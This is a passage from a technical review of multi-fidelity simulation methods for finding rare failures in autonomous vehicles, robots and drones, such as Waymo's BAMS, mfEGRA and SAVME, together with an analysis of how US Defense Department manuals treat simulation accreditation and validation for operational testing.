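Sinha and colleagues at Waymo, a self-driving company, built this model into a method called Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling (BAMS). They wanted it to find failures that engineers could fix and to estimate how often failures occur.

A scenario with a predicted failure probability of p contributes p(1 − p) to the uncertainty. This is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. BAMS averages it over the operating distribution and picks the run with the highest value of

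(expected fall in the average of p(1 − p)) / (cost of the run)

The average favors common kinds of scenario, because one run there reduces uncertainty about many similar ones. Sinha and colleagues prove that the average is never smaller than the variance of the model's failure-rate estimate, and they use it in place of that variance to save time. Computing the variance takes one calculation for every pair of scenarios, about a billion pairs in their data, while the average takes only one for each scenario.

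Their scenarios were 44,911 recorded stretches of real driving. Each had 32 simulated replays, which start from the recorded situation and predict how every road user would move. They found the shortest time to collision in each replay, then took the 25th percentile of the 32 values. They set the failure threshold so that 1% of the recordings, about 449, counted as near-accidents. The high-fidelity result used all 32 replays, while the low-fidelity result used 5 of them, picked at random, and took 5/32 as much computation.

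The method then works as follows:

1. A neural network reduces each recording to 12 numbers that describe the road, the other road users and the car's motion. Similar situations get similar numbers.
2. The tester spends the equivalent of 20 high-fidelity evaluations on random recordings and fits the Gaussian process.
3. The tester spends another 15 according to the rule, refits the model, and spends 15 more. A budget of 15 buys 15 high-fidelity results, 96 low-fidelity ones, or a mixture.
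4. Each recording gets a score of p raised to the power 2.5. The tester draws 2,246 recordings with probabilities in proportion to their scores and evaluates them in high fidelity.
5. The tester weights the near-accidents among them as in ordinary importance sampling.

Steps 2 and 3 use about 2% of the total budget but determine how the rest is spent. The first 20 recordings have an 18% chance of including a near-accident, but the model can still learn from them because it fits the time to collision rather than a yes/no result. Choosing runs in batches would also suit a test range, which needs its list of runs in advance.

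The operating distribution here is the list of recordings, each with probability 1/44,911, so computing the weights doesn't require a formula for how traffic behaves.

BAMS found 51% of the near-accidents, about 229, while random selection found about 22. Sinha and colleagues report this as a tenfold gain. They also report that the variance of the failure-rate estimate was 15 times smaller with BAMS than with their Monte Carlo baseline, and 6 times smaller than with importance sampling based on difficulty scores from earlier versions of the software.

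The 15-fold figure is too high. The formula for plain random sampling gives a relative variance (the variance divided by the square of the failure rate) of 0.044 for 2,246 runs at a failure rate of 1%. The Monte Carlo baseline had 0.135, probably because Sinha and colleagues gave each recording a random score and sampled by those scores, which adds noise that sampling with equal probabilities would not. Compared with the formula, BAMS reduces the variance about fivefold. The importance-sampling baseline had 0.054, slightly worse than plain sampling should be. The tenfold gain in near-accidents does not have this problem, since a random 5% of the recordings should contain about 5% of the near-accidents.

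A tester who only wanted to find failures could have done better still by evaluating the 2,246 recordings with the highest scores, without any random draw. That would have found about 80% of the near-accidents, but it would not have given an unbiased failure rate.

### What the cheap simulator added

Sinha and colleagues also ran versions of the method with parts removed:

| How the tester chose the 2,246 recordings | Recall | Relative variance |
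|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.048 | 0.135 |
| Difficulty scores from earlier software | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gaussian process, random training runs, high fidelity only | 0.368 | 0.057 |
| Gaussian process, random training runs, both fidelities | 0.460 | 0.014 |
| Gaussian process, training runs chosen by the rule, high fidelity only | 0.388 | 0.0097 |
| Gaussian process, training runs chosen by the rule, both fidelities (BAMS) | 0.511 | 0.0085 |

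Most of the gain in recall comes from the Gaussian process, which reached 0.368 with randomly chosen recordings and no low-fidelity results. Adding low-fidelity results to the full method raised recall from 0.388 to 0.511, or about 55 more near-accidents for the same budget. For the failure-rate estimate, low-fidelity results cut the variance by a factor of four with random training runs, but made little difference when the rule chose the runs (0.0085 and 0.0097 are within the margin of error of each other).

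This low-fidelity simulator was unusually easy to learn from because its error is almost pure sampling noise. It uses the same replays and leaves out no physics, sensors or software, so nothing in the experiment corresponds to the strait's lost radar contact. Sinha and colleagues mention more realistic examples of low-fidelity simulators, such as one where other road users don't react to the car, but did not test them. They also chose the 5 replays and the power of 2.5 by comparing results on these same recordings, where they already knew every near-accident. A tester facing a new system could not tune the method this way.

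### Searching for the boundary or for the worst case

*mfEGRA* (Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox, 2019), which the Air Force helped to fund, also models each simulator's output as the high-fidelity result plus an error. It uses this model to map the boundary between success and failure. The method first selects a scenario whose predicted outcome is both uncertain and close to the failure limit. It then selects the simulator expected to give the most information about the boundary for the computing time it needs.

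They compared this with a search that uses only the high-fidelity model. The table gives the cost, in equivalent high-fidelity runs, of getting the median error in the failure probability below 0.1%:

| Test problem | Failure probability | High fidelity only | Several fidelities | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial function, 2 inputs | 30% | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| Acoustic horn, 3 inputs | 38% | 25 | 19 | 24% |
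| The same, choosing from a fixed random sample | 38% | 22 | 12 | 45% |
| Acoustic horn, 4 inputs, fixed random sample | 0.7% | 48 | 25 | 48% |

mfEGRA never cuts computation by as much as half, even though the low-fidelity models needed 40 to 1,000 times less computation, because it still needs high-fidelity runs to learn their error. Its final estimate also comes entirely from the statistical model, with no safeguard if that model is wrong. BAMS ends with a round of weighted high-fidelity runs that keeps its estimate unbiased in that case.

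Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, look for the worst failure. They score each run by how far the system stays within its safety requirements, with a negative score for a violation. If there are several requirements, the lowest margin counts. Their model links the simulators by

high(x) = η · low(x) + gap(x)

where η is a constant and the gap has its own Gaussian process. Before each run, their multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization picks the scenario and simulator that should most reduce the uncertainty about where the worst score lies, divided by cost.

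They tested it on controllers for five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, driving on a highway, driving through a merge, and driving around a roundabout. On average, it used 2.7% to 70% less computation per confirmed failure than Bayesian optimization with only the high-fidelity simulator. When it had one low-fidelity simulator alongside the high-fidelity one, it made 8% to 27% of its runs in high fidelity.

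Adding a third simulator of medium detail had mixed effects. In the merging task, one of the two arrangements saved 58% and the other only 2.7%. The search there made half its runs in high fidelity with three simulators available, and 8% with two.

The high-fidelity search found more real failures per run in four of the five tasks, so the benefit of multi-fidelity search depends on how much less computation a low-fidelity run takes. Shahrooei and colleagues also adjust that difference for how closely the simulators' trajectories agree, so the savings they report don't convert directly into hours.

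### Switching simulators in the middle of a run

Beard and Baheri use reinforcement learning and choose the simulator at every time step. Their program controls an adversary that tries to make the system under test fail. For each simulator, the program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation and treats the result as known once the count is high enough.

The program starts in the lowest-fidelity simulator and moves up a level after ten known steps in a row. If it then meets five unknown steps in a row, and the lower simulator has not covered that situation either, it moves back down to explore there with less computation. It uses low-fidelity results to guide the search at higher levels, and replaces them with high-fidelity results wherever it has reliable ones. At the end, it discards any failure that can't happen in the highest-fidelity simulator.

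The test used a four-by-four grid where the adversary tried to block or hit another moving agent. Puddles made an agent's moves fail 80% of the time, and the low-fidelity version left them out. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a single-fidelity learner, over 25 trials. The advantage had disappeared by the time both had learned the grid thoroughly.

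Early results matter most when a tester can't finish the search, but this evidence is limited. Two agents on 16 squares have only 256 possible arrangements, so a program can count visits to each one. A vessel's position, speed and surroundings vary continuously, so it would almost never be in exactly the same situation twice. Beard and Baheri acknowledge that their method handles only discrete problems. Like the backward algorithm, it needs simulators that can start in the middle of a run.

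### Learning which details to leave out

A tester without a suitable fast simulator may still have a detailed one with dozens of settings. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) learns which settings to turn down. Its experiments used a commercial driving simulator with 16 settings, including the time step, shadows, the camera's viewing distance and the number of times a lidar beam can bounce. The car braked according to what its simulated camera and lidar detected.

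During training, the method runs every scenario twice, once at full detail and once with the settings under trial. The trial settings succeed if both runs have the same outcome and the trial run finishes within a set share of the full-detail running time. The method counts how often each value of each setting succeeds and how often it doesn't. To choose the next value for a setting, it draws a plausible success rate for each possible value from these counts and picks the value with the highest rate. This favors values that have often succeeded but still gives values with few trials a chance. The method learns which scenarios to run in the same way, except that a scenario succeeds when the car fails in the full-detail run.

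After 500 such pairs of runs on eight types of crash, Schlichting and colleagues measured the result in 100 further runs:

| Limit on running time | Share of runs with a real failure that the cheap version also showed | Average running time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, random scenarios | 17% | 100% | 1 |
| 40% | 41% | 26% | 9 |
| 30% | 74% | 25% | 18 |
| 20% | 29% | 22% | 8 |

The 18-fold speedup came about equally from better scenarios, which made failures 4.4 times as frequent, and lower-fidelity settings, which made each run 4 times as fast. The other two limits gave speedups of about 9-fold. Any settings that meet the 30% limit also meet the 40% limit, so much of the difference may be due to luck in training.

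Even though it ran everything twice during training, the method had found more failures after 50 to 80 minutes, before training ended, than random full-detail runs had in the same time. On two new types of crash, starting from the learned settings found 50% to 100% more failures than learning them from scratch.

Rewarding agreement between simulators works here because failures are common. When failures are as rare as in the strait, two simulators agree on nearly every run regardless of their faults, so almost any fast setting would look like a success. The search for failure-prone scenarios reduces this problem, but only after it has found some failures. The method also judges each setting separately, so it can miss two settings that mislead only when combined. *SimFusion* (2026) goes further by using a classifier to predict whether two driving simulators will agree on each scenario, then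 choosing between them based on that prediction.

### From a proxy to a real machine

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, August 2026), by researchers at MIT and Nvidia, applies the idea to pairs of systems that may have less in common than two simulators. Each pair has a proxy, which takes few resources to run, and a target, which takes many and can be a real machine. The researchers want to find as many different failures of the target as possible and do not estimate a failure rate.

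A neural network, trained on the target runs so far, predicts how badly the target will do in each scenario. The method then adjusts the prediction with a control variate, using only scenarios similar to the candidate:

adjusted severity = Ŷₙ + β (P̄ₖ − P̄ₙ)

Here Ŷₙ is the network's average prediction for n similar scenarios, P̄ₙ is the proxy's average severity in the same scenarios, and P̄ₖ is its average severity in k other nearby scenarios. The method sets β according to how closely the proxy follows the predictions in that neighborhood. It starts from the candidates least like those already tested, keeps the ones whose adjusted severity counts as a failure, and spreads each batch of tests across them.

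The hardware test used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Each scenario was a command for forward, sideways and turning speed, and a large average difference between commanded and actual speed counted as a failure. The proxy was a simulated robot under a different control program. About 60% of the 30 runs on the real robot exposed failures, compared with 50% for BAMS. The most severe failures appeared in 20% of runs, compared with none for BAMS. Parashar and colleagues repeated this only twice, so the difference between 60% and 50% could easily be chance. Many of the failures happened near the cardboard boxes around the test area, where the robot's obstacle avoidance stopped it.

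In a driving task with 170 runs, 32% of the scenarios the new method chose were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS and 21% to 23% for random choice. Parashar and colleagues attribute BAMS's weaker result to its Gaussian process, which scales poorly to more runs and more complex scenarios. Each driving scenario consisted of 384 numbers, while Sinha and colleagues had reduced theirs to 12. In a robot-arm task, the new method found grasps that worked in the proxy but failed in the target, which screening would have missed.

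How much the proxy itself helped depended on the task. In the driving task, its results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the network's predictions in the failure regions. The share of failures was slightly higher without the proxy, 35% instead of 32%, but the failures were less varied. In a test of how well a vision system detects cars, the proxy was a computer-generated copy of real street scenes. The correlation was about 0.5, and using the proxy raised the share of failures from 17% to 24%.

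The adjustment is weaker than an ordinary control variate because Ŷₙ is an average of predictions, not of real target results. If the network is wrong about a whole region, the proxy can reduce the noise in the network's predictions but not their bias. Parashar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the network's training data are not a random sample, since the method selected them.

### Smooth models and sudden failures

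All methods that use a Gaussian process assume that similar scenarios have similar results and, more importantly, similar errors. Autonomy software often breaks this assumption when it makes decisions. Suppose the vessel crosses ahead of slow ferries and waits for fast ones. As the ferry's speed rises, the vessel passes closer to the ferry's bow, down to 150 meters, which is a failure. Once the ferry is fast enough, the software decides to wait, and the closest distance jumps to 900 meters.

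Suppose the decision changes at 12.0 knots in the low-fidelity simulator and at 12.4 knots in the high-fidelity one, because the detailed hull accelerates differently. The simulators agree at every other speed. Between 12.0 and 12.4 knots, the low-fidelity vessel waits safely while the high-fidelity vessel cuts across the bow, and the error is 750 meters. If the tester has run both simulators at 9, 11, 13 and 15 knots, the model has four errors of zero as data and will predict, with little uncertainty, that the error is close to zero in between. It will then accept the low-fidelity result at 12.2 knots and use the high-fidelity runs elsewhere.

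A tester could find this gap with a few more paired runs if ferry speed were the only quantity that varied. With twenty varying quantities, a narrow gap could be in far too many places to check them all. The experiments above trained their models on a few dozen expensive runs, or a couple of hundred at most.

Research on Gaussian processes describes the same difficulty for a single simulator. *Mind the Jumps* (2025) notes that even a subtle change in the inputs can cause an abrupt shift in the output, while the standard model applies the same smoothness everywhere. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) shows that, on a function with one jump, the model blurs the jump because a single length scale has to serve both the jump and the smooth parts.

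*Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) gives an example from certification. A controller keeps power lines from overloading by ordering renewable plants to produce less, so the lines' behavior changes abruptly at the point where the orders begin. With few runs near that point, the Gaussian process confidently predicted overloads that the controller prevented, which made both the failure probability and the certification decision wrong. More runs near that point corrected the model, but a tester has to know roughly where it is to add them.

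Some newer models allow for jumps. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025), for instance, deals with outputs that switch between two levels. These models still need results from both sides of a jump. In the ferry example, the error jumps up and back down within 0.4 knots, so only a paired run inside that range would reveal it.

The published tests mostly avoid the problem. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an artificial function in which each low-fidelity model is the high-fidelity model plus a sine wave, so the error is smooth by construction. Shahrooei and colleagues admit that their safety scores are not continuous and that a linear relationship between simulators may be too simple.

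The assumption that the error is independent of the high-fidelity result is also a problem. In the strait, the low-fidelity simulator is accurate in ordinary crossings but badly wrong when the radar loses a fishing boat, which is also when the vessel fails. Each ordinary crossing that the tester runs in both simulators raises the model's confidence in the low-fidelity one.

Even then, the final step of BAMS keeps the estimate unbiased, but only in the sense that it is right on average, as with the hundred testers and their rare, heavily weighted failures. If the model gives a failing scenario a failure probability of 0.001, BAMS draws it about 5.6 million times less often than one with a probability of 0.5. Defensive importance sampling would limit the problem here too, but it would find fewer failures.

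## What defense evaluators accept from a simulation

All of these methods treat the high-fidelity simulator's result as the reference. An evaluator advising on whether to field the vessel cannot, because the high-fidelity simulator is also a model and may be wrong. A failure probability from it can support a fielding decision only if someone has shown that the simulator is fit for that use.

Two US Department of Defense (DoD) manuals that took effect in December 2024 set rules for what evaluators accept from a simulation. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (DoD Manual 5000.102, 2024), the simulation manual, governs simulations used in operational and live-fire testing. In operational testing, an independent agency judges whether a system works under realistic conditions, while live-fire testing examines how well the system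 survives attack and how lethal it is. The AI manual (DoD Manual 5000.101, 2024) covers the same two kinds of testing for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but it excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature.

DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice rather than rules for the earlier stage, when a program is still looking for faults to fix.

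Neither manual had changed by July 2026, according to the official list of issuances from the Department of War (DoW), as DoD now calls itself. The Defense Acquisition University (DAU)'s *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows an April 2026 change to the general acquisition instruction. It still dates the instruction that the two manuals implement, DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), to December 2024. The guidebook may change sooner, since DoD plans to revise it fairly often.

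### Accreditation for a stated use

The simulation manual applies to models that help produce "results for record", the results used in the official evaluation, by replacing live data that would otherwise be required. It covers pure software, hardware-in-the-loop benches, digital twins and mixtures of real and simulated vehicles, so the high-fidelity simulator is not exempt, however detailed it is.

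The agency that runs operational tests also decides whether to accredit a simulation for them. DoD requires the agency to write down its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. It may accredit a simulation only for a particular use, and only in the range of conditions where validation is complete. For example, accreditation of the strait simulator for passing distances in calm weather does not cover storms or estimates of how often the vessel fails. If the program is on the Pentagon's test oversight list, the agency must accredit the simulation before the runs for record, unless the operational test office grants a waiver.

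### What counts as validation data

DoD expects testers to compare the simulation with live data gathered under matching conditions, across as much of the operating range as possible. They must also show in advance that they will have enough data, for example with a power analysis, which calculates how likely a test is to detect an error of a given size.

A power analysis for the strait shows that a few live runs can reveal little about rare failures. Suppose the high-fidelity simulator gives a failure probability of 0.1%, but the real vessel fails in 5% of crossings. In 24 live crossings, the number the Keyport team had, there is a 29% chance that the vessel never fails and nobody notices the simulator's error. The tester needs 59 crossings for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or 299 if the real failure rate is 1%, ten times the simulated one.

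Live tests can therefore check a simulator of rare failures mostly indirectly. Every crossing gives a passing distance, and a few dozen distances can expose a bad hull model. But close agreement between simulated and live results on ordinary distances is only weak evidence about rare failures, as it is when comparing two simulators.

The simulation manual also allows testers to validate a model in parts. They could measure the vessel's turning circle in one trial and, in another, record how often its radar loses a fishing boat among waves. Neither trial requires a near-collision, and the second would reveal the fault that the low-fidelity simulator cannot show. DoD also wants testers to check the connections between the parts, since a good radar model and a good hull model may still exchange data incorrectly.

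The manual bars testers from validating a model with the data they used to build, fit or train it. If the Keyport team had used its 24 runs to correct the poor tidal data, it would have needed more runs to validate the correction. This rule is hard to follow because the manual also calls for testers to repeatedly predict a result, test it live and refine the model. Data used to refine the model can't then be used to validate it, so a program has to reserve some live runs for validation.

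Where live data are missing, DoD allows substitutes such as sensitivity analysis, expert review and comparison with a high-fidelity model. Most studies of multi-fidelity methods use this last comparison, but the DoD manual allows it only as a fallback. Even with it, a simulation may not be accredited for conditions that lack live data.

The manual also permits statistical surrogates, which it calls emulators or metamodels, to help testers understand simulation results and quantify their uncertainty. For conditions without live data, testers must report the simulation's limitations along with the results. A failure probability computed entirely from a Gaussian process, like mfEGRA's final estimate, would need a good deal of supporting evidence.

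### Live tests and stated uncertainty

DoD treats simulation as a supplement to live testing and warns in the guidebook against viewing it as a replacement. In the AI manual, DoD asks testers to use simulation for "infrequent and dangerous conditions", and to combine real systems with virtual ones so that they can explore failures safely. DoD also accepts simulation for unavailable threats and for battles too large or dangerous to stage. But the parent instruction still requires dedicated operational tests of a production-representative system.

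Rare failures fit these exceptions well. Nobody would stage 100,000 crossings of a busy strait or steer a real ferry toward the vessel as a test. Live data are also hardest to get for these failures, so the evaluator most needs the simulation in the cases where it is hardest to validate.

Every simulation report has to state its uncertainty, assumptions and limitations, along with the live data behind its validation. DoD separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks with more runs, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. After 500 hours, the systematic error in the low-fidelity estimate for the strait is five times the statistical error.

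Reports must quantify both statistical and systematic error, even where no live data exist for comparison. In those cases, the manual allows rough estimates from educated guesses. This is better than leaving out the systematic error, but a guess about how many failures a simulator misses could easily be wrong by more than the statistical error.

### May an unaccredited simulator choose the tests?

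In screening and importance sampling, the low-fidelity simulator chooses scenarios but contributes no results to the final count. A program might therefore hope to accredit only the high-fidelity simulator. DoD's texts support this in some cases but do not settle the question in others.

The guidebook recommends multi-fidelity simulation. Testers first run very large batches of fast, simplified simulations to "cull the state space", dropping conditions where the system is sure to fail or will easily succeed. They then use accurate, expensive tests on the remaining conditions. If the accurate results disagree with the simplified ones, DoD advises testers to find and fix the flaw in the simpler model, then repeat the affected runs. The guidebook's list of tools for finding conditions where the outcome is uncertain includes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which was used to choose the Keyport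 runs.

Comparing the two sets of results exposes spurious failures, but not the missed ones among the crossings that the tester has already dropped.

Whether the low-fidelity simulator needs its own accreditation depends first on what it is used to select. At Keyport, it was used to select live runs. The results for record in such a test are live data, and simulation has not replaced any live testing, so the simulation manual does not appear to apply.

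The answer is less clear if a low-fidelity simulator chooses which scenarios to run in an accredited one. The manual also covers models that "support the delivery" of results for record. Evaluators could argue that a screening tool only supports planning, or that the final figure depends on which scenarios the tool picked, particularly in screening, where nobody reruns the scenarios it did not flag. The manual does not mention simulators that only select tests, so it does not settle the question.

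DoD (2024) reissued Instruction 5000.61, its department-wide rule on accrediting simulations, three months before the two manuals. According to the guidebook's summary, it requires accreditation for every model that supports the department's processes, products or decisions. Choosing tests is a decision, so on a strict reading the low-fidelity simulator needs accreditation too. But the agency would accredit it for choosing tests, a much less demanding use than predicting how often the vessel fails.

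| Use of the low-fidelity simulator | What its results affect | Does it need accreditation? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing live tests | The test plan | Apparently not under the simulation manual, but perhaps under Instruction 5000.61 |
| Choosing runs for an accredited simulator | The test plan, and through it the estimate | Unclear under the simulation manual, and probably yes under Instruction 5000.61 |
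| Correcting the estimate as a control variate | The reported figure | Yes, if the figure stands in for live data |
| Training a surrogate that supplies the estimate | The reported figure | Yes, if the figure stands in for live data |

Under these rules, a low-fidelity simulator used as a control variate needs validation, because its results enter the reported figure and the simulation manual makes no exception for a method that corrects its own errors. A statistician could reasonably object that validation is unnecessary, since the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor. A program could ask the agency to accredit the simulator for use as a control variate only, with the paired runs as evidence.

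None of the texts gives criteria for accrediting a simulator that only chooses tests. Recall, the share of high-fidelity failures that the simulator flags, would be the natural criterion, but the AI manual defines recall and precision as measures of the AI under test. In the strait, estimating recall from just 20 high-fidelity failures would take about 20,000 hours of random runs, compared with 1,200 hours for the screening itself. Even then, a simulator with a true recall of 0.8 could easily score anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 1.

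DoD requires test plans to record any simulation that supports the test objectives, even one that needs no accreditation. Validation plans must also list the specific test points to run in the simulation. An adaptive method cannot supply this list because it chooses each run after seeing the last one. But the parent instruction calls for better sequential testing with Bayesian methods, in which earlier results determine later tests. A program could try to satisfy both by fixing the selection rule in advance and listing only the starting points, but the evaluators would need to agree.

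The AI manual requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see. This rule covers data used to test AI models, but the same reasoning applies to simulated scenarios. If testers send the 80 confirmed failures to the developers, who then fix the software until all 80 pass, those scenarios can no longer provide independent evidence. Testers need new scenarios for the final evaluation, preferably drawn at random from the operating distribution.

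### The case for pooling evidence

Defense programs usually test in separate phases, run first by the contractor, then by the government's developmental testers, and then by the operational testers. Each group has its own aims and test conditions, and much of what one group learns never reaches the next.

Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, argue that AI makes this separation too wasteful. An AI system needs far more test data than live trials can provide, and its behavior changes whenever its developers retrain it. Seif and colleagues therefore want evaluators to treat every simulation and test, at every level of fidelity, as part of one "body of evidence" that grows over the system's life. The group includes researchers from Purdue and Virginia Tech and a member of the Pentagon's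 operational test office, though the views are their own.

They propose five actions:

1. Developers share summaries of their test data, since the full data are often proprietary.
2. Everyone documents the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test.
3. Researchers measure how the models differ and how those differences affect performance.
4. Evaluators combine tests that had full, partial or no access to the system's internals.
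5. Researchers develop methods for merging all these sources into one assessment.

Their example is a drone that finds and tracks people and vehicles on video. A map of its errors showed that most missed or wrong detections were near the edges of the picture. A contractor could hand over such a map without releasing any training data, and government testers would know where to place their targets. For lower-fidelity versions of the test, the group blurred the video or used a cheaper drone with a worse camera.

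The example illustrates the first two actions better than the last, because Seif and colleagues do not merge the results from different fidelities into one estimate. They list candidate methods for doing so, including Bayesian ones, and leave adapting them to AI systems for future work.

Pooling can go wrong at the merging step. Suppose a tester has 10,000 high-fidelity crossings with 10 failures and a million low-fidelity crossings with 2,000. Adding them together gives a failure probability of 0.2%, because the low-fidelity runs far outnumber the others. Counting each low-fidelity run as a hundredth of a high-fidelity one gives 0.15%, still 50% above the reference value of 0.1%. Discounting weaker evidence reduces its influence but does not correct its bias. To correct the bias, the tester has to know how the two simulators differ, as in the third action, or use an unbiased method such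 as a control variate.

DoD adopted a similar position nine months later. The parent instruction calls for combining contractor, developmental, operational and live-fire data with simulation results. As a safeguard, it adds a formal scoring process in which evaluators decide which earlier data may count toward the operational evaluation. The process must include a review of accepted data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. For autonomy software that changes every few weeks, this review could become a large part of the work.

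### Ordering tests by how much doubt they remove

Purdue researchers have since proposed a way to decide which test to run next. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, start from a list of requirements and a range of possible simulations, each with its own fidelity and cost. For each requirement, the tester holds a probability P that the system satisfies it. They measure the remaining doubt by its Shannon entropy:

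H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂ (1 − P)

The entropy is 1 bit when P is 50%, and falls toward zero as the tester becomes sure either way. The tester chooses the next test using a scoring formula based on uncertainty and cost, runs that test, and updates P by Bayes' rule. This repeats until the entropy is below 0.01, when the tester is about 99.9% sure.

In an invented example for the strait, such a rule ranks tests by the expected fall in entropy per hour. The tester is initially 50% sure that the vessel meets a requirement. A vessel that meets it passes a low-fidelity test 90% of the time and a high-fidelity test 99% of the time. For a vessel that does not meet it, the pass rates are 30% and 5%. A low-fidelity test takes 36 seconds and is expected to remove 0.30 bits of uncertainty, while a high-fidelity test takes an hour and is expected to remove 0.82 bits. The rule chooses the low-fidelity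 simulator first because it is expected to remove about 36 times as much uncertainty per hour.

If the tester treats every result as independent, seven consecutive low-fidelity passes raise P to 99.95% and end the testing after about four minutes, with no high-fidelity runs. This would be a serious mistake if the simulator leaves out radar clutter, because all seven runs share the omission. Seif and colleagues make it possible to avoid this mistake by defining separate probabilities for meeting a requirement in each simulation and in actual operation. The outcome then depends on how strongly a pass in one simulation counts as evidence about operation, which the tester can learn only by comparing the simulation with better ones or with live tests.

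One test applied the method to YOLOv8, a widely used program for detecting objects in images, as the perception system of a self-driving car in a roundabout. The scene was simulated in the Unity game engine, with parts of the images covered to imitate an obstructed view. The system had to work in rain, in direct overhead sunlight and with a quarter of its view blocked at random, with an average confidence above 80% in detecting vehicles. The method used 41% fewer resources to reach the stopping point and explored more of the available simulations.

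The experiment measured testing cost and the tester's remaining uncertainty. It shows that the tester became confident sooner, but not how often the conclusions would hold in a real roundabout. The requirements also barely cover rare failures. A detector could have an average confidence above 80% and still miss one motorcycle in a thousand. Waymo's method, Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling, makes a similar trade-off between uncertainty and cost, but for individual scenarios, where a tester is more likely to find such a miss.

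The Purdue group also wants to calculate how much the government should pay for access to a contractor's data and models. If access to the training data would remove as much doubt as a month of tests, a program office could compare what each costs before it signs the contract.

### Two DARPA programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is working on fast models for autonomy in two programs with different aims.

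Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) develops autonomy for groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. Part of the program aims to build models that are fast enough for this work, provide uncertainty estimates and improve with more data. Such models would suit methods that choose a simulator for each run, because those methods require an estimate of where the low-fidelity simulator may be wrong. They would also help a program meet DoD's requirement to state uncertainty.

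Testers would still have to validate the uncertainty estimates. If a model gives a 90% range for each result, about 900 of 1,000 real results should fall inside their ranges. But a model can pass that check even if its range is much too narrow for the one engagement in a thousand where a sensor fails, because a single case hardly changes the total.

The other program, Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT), concerns training rather than test evidence. Developers often train a controller in one detailed simulator and find that it performs worse on the real machine. TIAMAT instead uses many diverse low-fidelity simulations. A controller that works in all of them may have learned something that also holds in the real world, even though each simulation is inaccurate in a different way.

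Even if that approach works, it will not make the simulations better at predicting failures. A simulator with exaggerated currents might train a vessel to keep a safer distance, but it would give the wrong failure probability for that vessel. If testers then searched for failures in the same simulators, they would mostly be testing the vessel in conditions it had already trained in.

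## Whether the two simulators fail in the same places

Almost every use of a low-fidelity simulator works best when the autonomy fails in the same scenarios there as in the detailed simulator. Engineers disagree about how often that happens. Screening relies on a large overlap, while methods that choose a simulator for each run allow for differences.

In principle, a tester can measure the overlap simply by running the same scenarios in both simulators and comparing the results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. A similar gap separates a fast simulator from a detailed one. The measurements below cover both kinds of gap, but they come from self-driving software, small robot cars and a search-and-rescue drone, not from military systems.

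### How a low-fidelity simulator misleads

The defense examples in this part are all hypothetical.

A simulator will miss a failure if it leaves out the cause. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training quadrotor control software, lists aerodynamics, vehicle dynamics, latency and sensor noise as unavoidable differences between a simulator and a real drone. For example, two uncrewed aircraft in formation might each steer by position reports that arrive 0.3 seconds late. If the gap between them closes at 20 meters per second, each aircraft's information is 6 meters out of date. A simulator that passes on positions without delay will never show the resulting collision. Leaving out tracking errors has the same effect. If the simulator gives an interceptor the true identity of each drone, the interceptor can't confuse two drones when their paths cross. A guided search doesn't help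 in either case, because nothing in the low-fidelity result changes as the scenario gets closer to the real failure.

Sometimes the low-fidelity simulator reproduces a failure but under the wrong conditions. Suppose a small uncrewed boat rolls dangerously when waves arrive every 6.0 to 6.3 seconds, close to the natural rolling period of its hull. A simplified hull model predicts this at 5.6 to 5.9 seconds. The error is only 0.4 seconds, but the two simulators have no failures in common. A rare failure covers a small part of the operating distribution, so a shift that would hardly matter for a common failure can reduce recall to zero. This error is easier to fix than a missing cause, because a few high-fidelity runs at wave periods near the flagged ones would find the real failure.

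A coarse time step can hide a failure that the simulator otherwise models correctly. Say two drones fly head-on at a closing speed of 60 meters per second, and any distance under 2 meters counts as a collision. They are that close for only 0.067 seconds. A simulator that checks the distance every 0.1 seconds will miss a third of these collisions, and which ones it misses depends on when the checks fall.

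A guided search also needs the low-fidelity simulator to rank scenarios correctly, because it moves toward the ones that rank worse. For example, when an uncrewed helicopter lands on a frigate in a simulator with uniform wind, landings get harder as the wind gets stronger, so the search tries stronger winds. In a detailed airflow model, the worst case might be a moderate wind from one side that sends turbulence from the hangar across the deck. The search would then move away from the real failures and could do worse than random sampling.

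### Agreement no better than chance

*SimFusion*, the study that predicts whether two driving simulators will agree, also measured how often they do. It used two driving systems that research vehicles run on real roads. Autoware Mini, a complete system with its own obstacle detection, had to handle a pedestrian crossing the road and a slower car cutting in. FrenetiX, which plans the car's path, had to change lanes on a highway.

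Each system had its own pair of simulators. For Autoware Mini, the high-fidelity simulator was CARLA, which generates laser measurements and models the car as a rigid body. The low-fidelity one gave the software the true positions of obstacles and used a simple motion model. For FrenetiX, the high-fidelity simulator was BeamNG.tech, which has photorealistic scenes and deformable vehicles, and the low-fidelity one was CommonRoad, a lightweight two-dimensional simulator.

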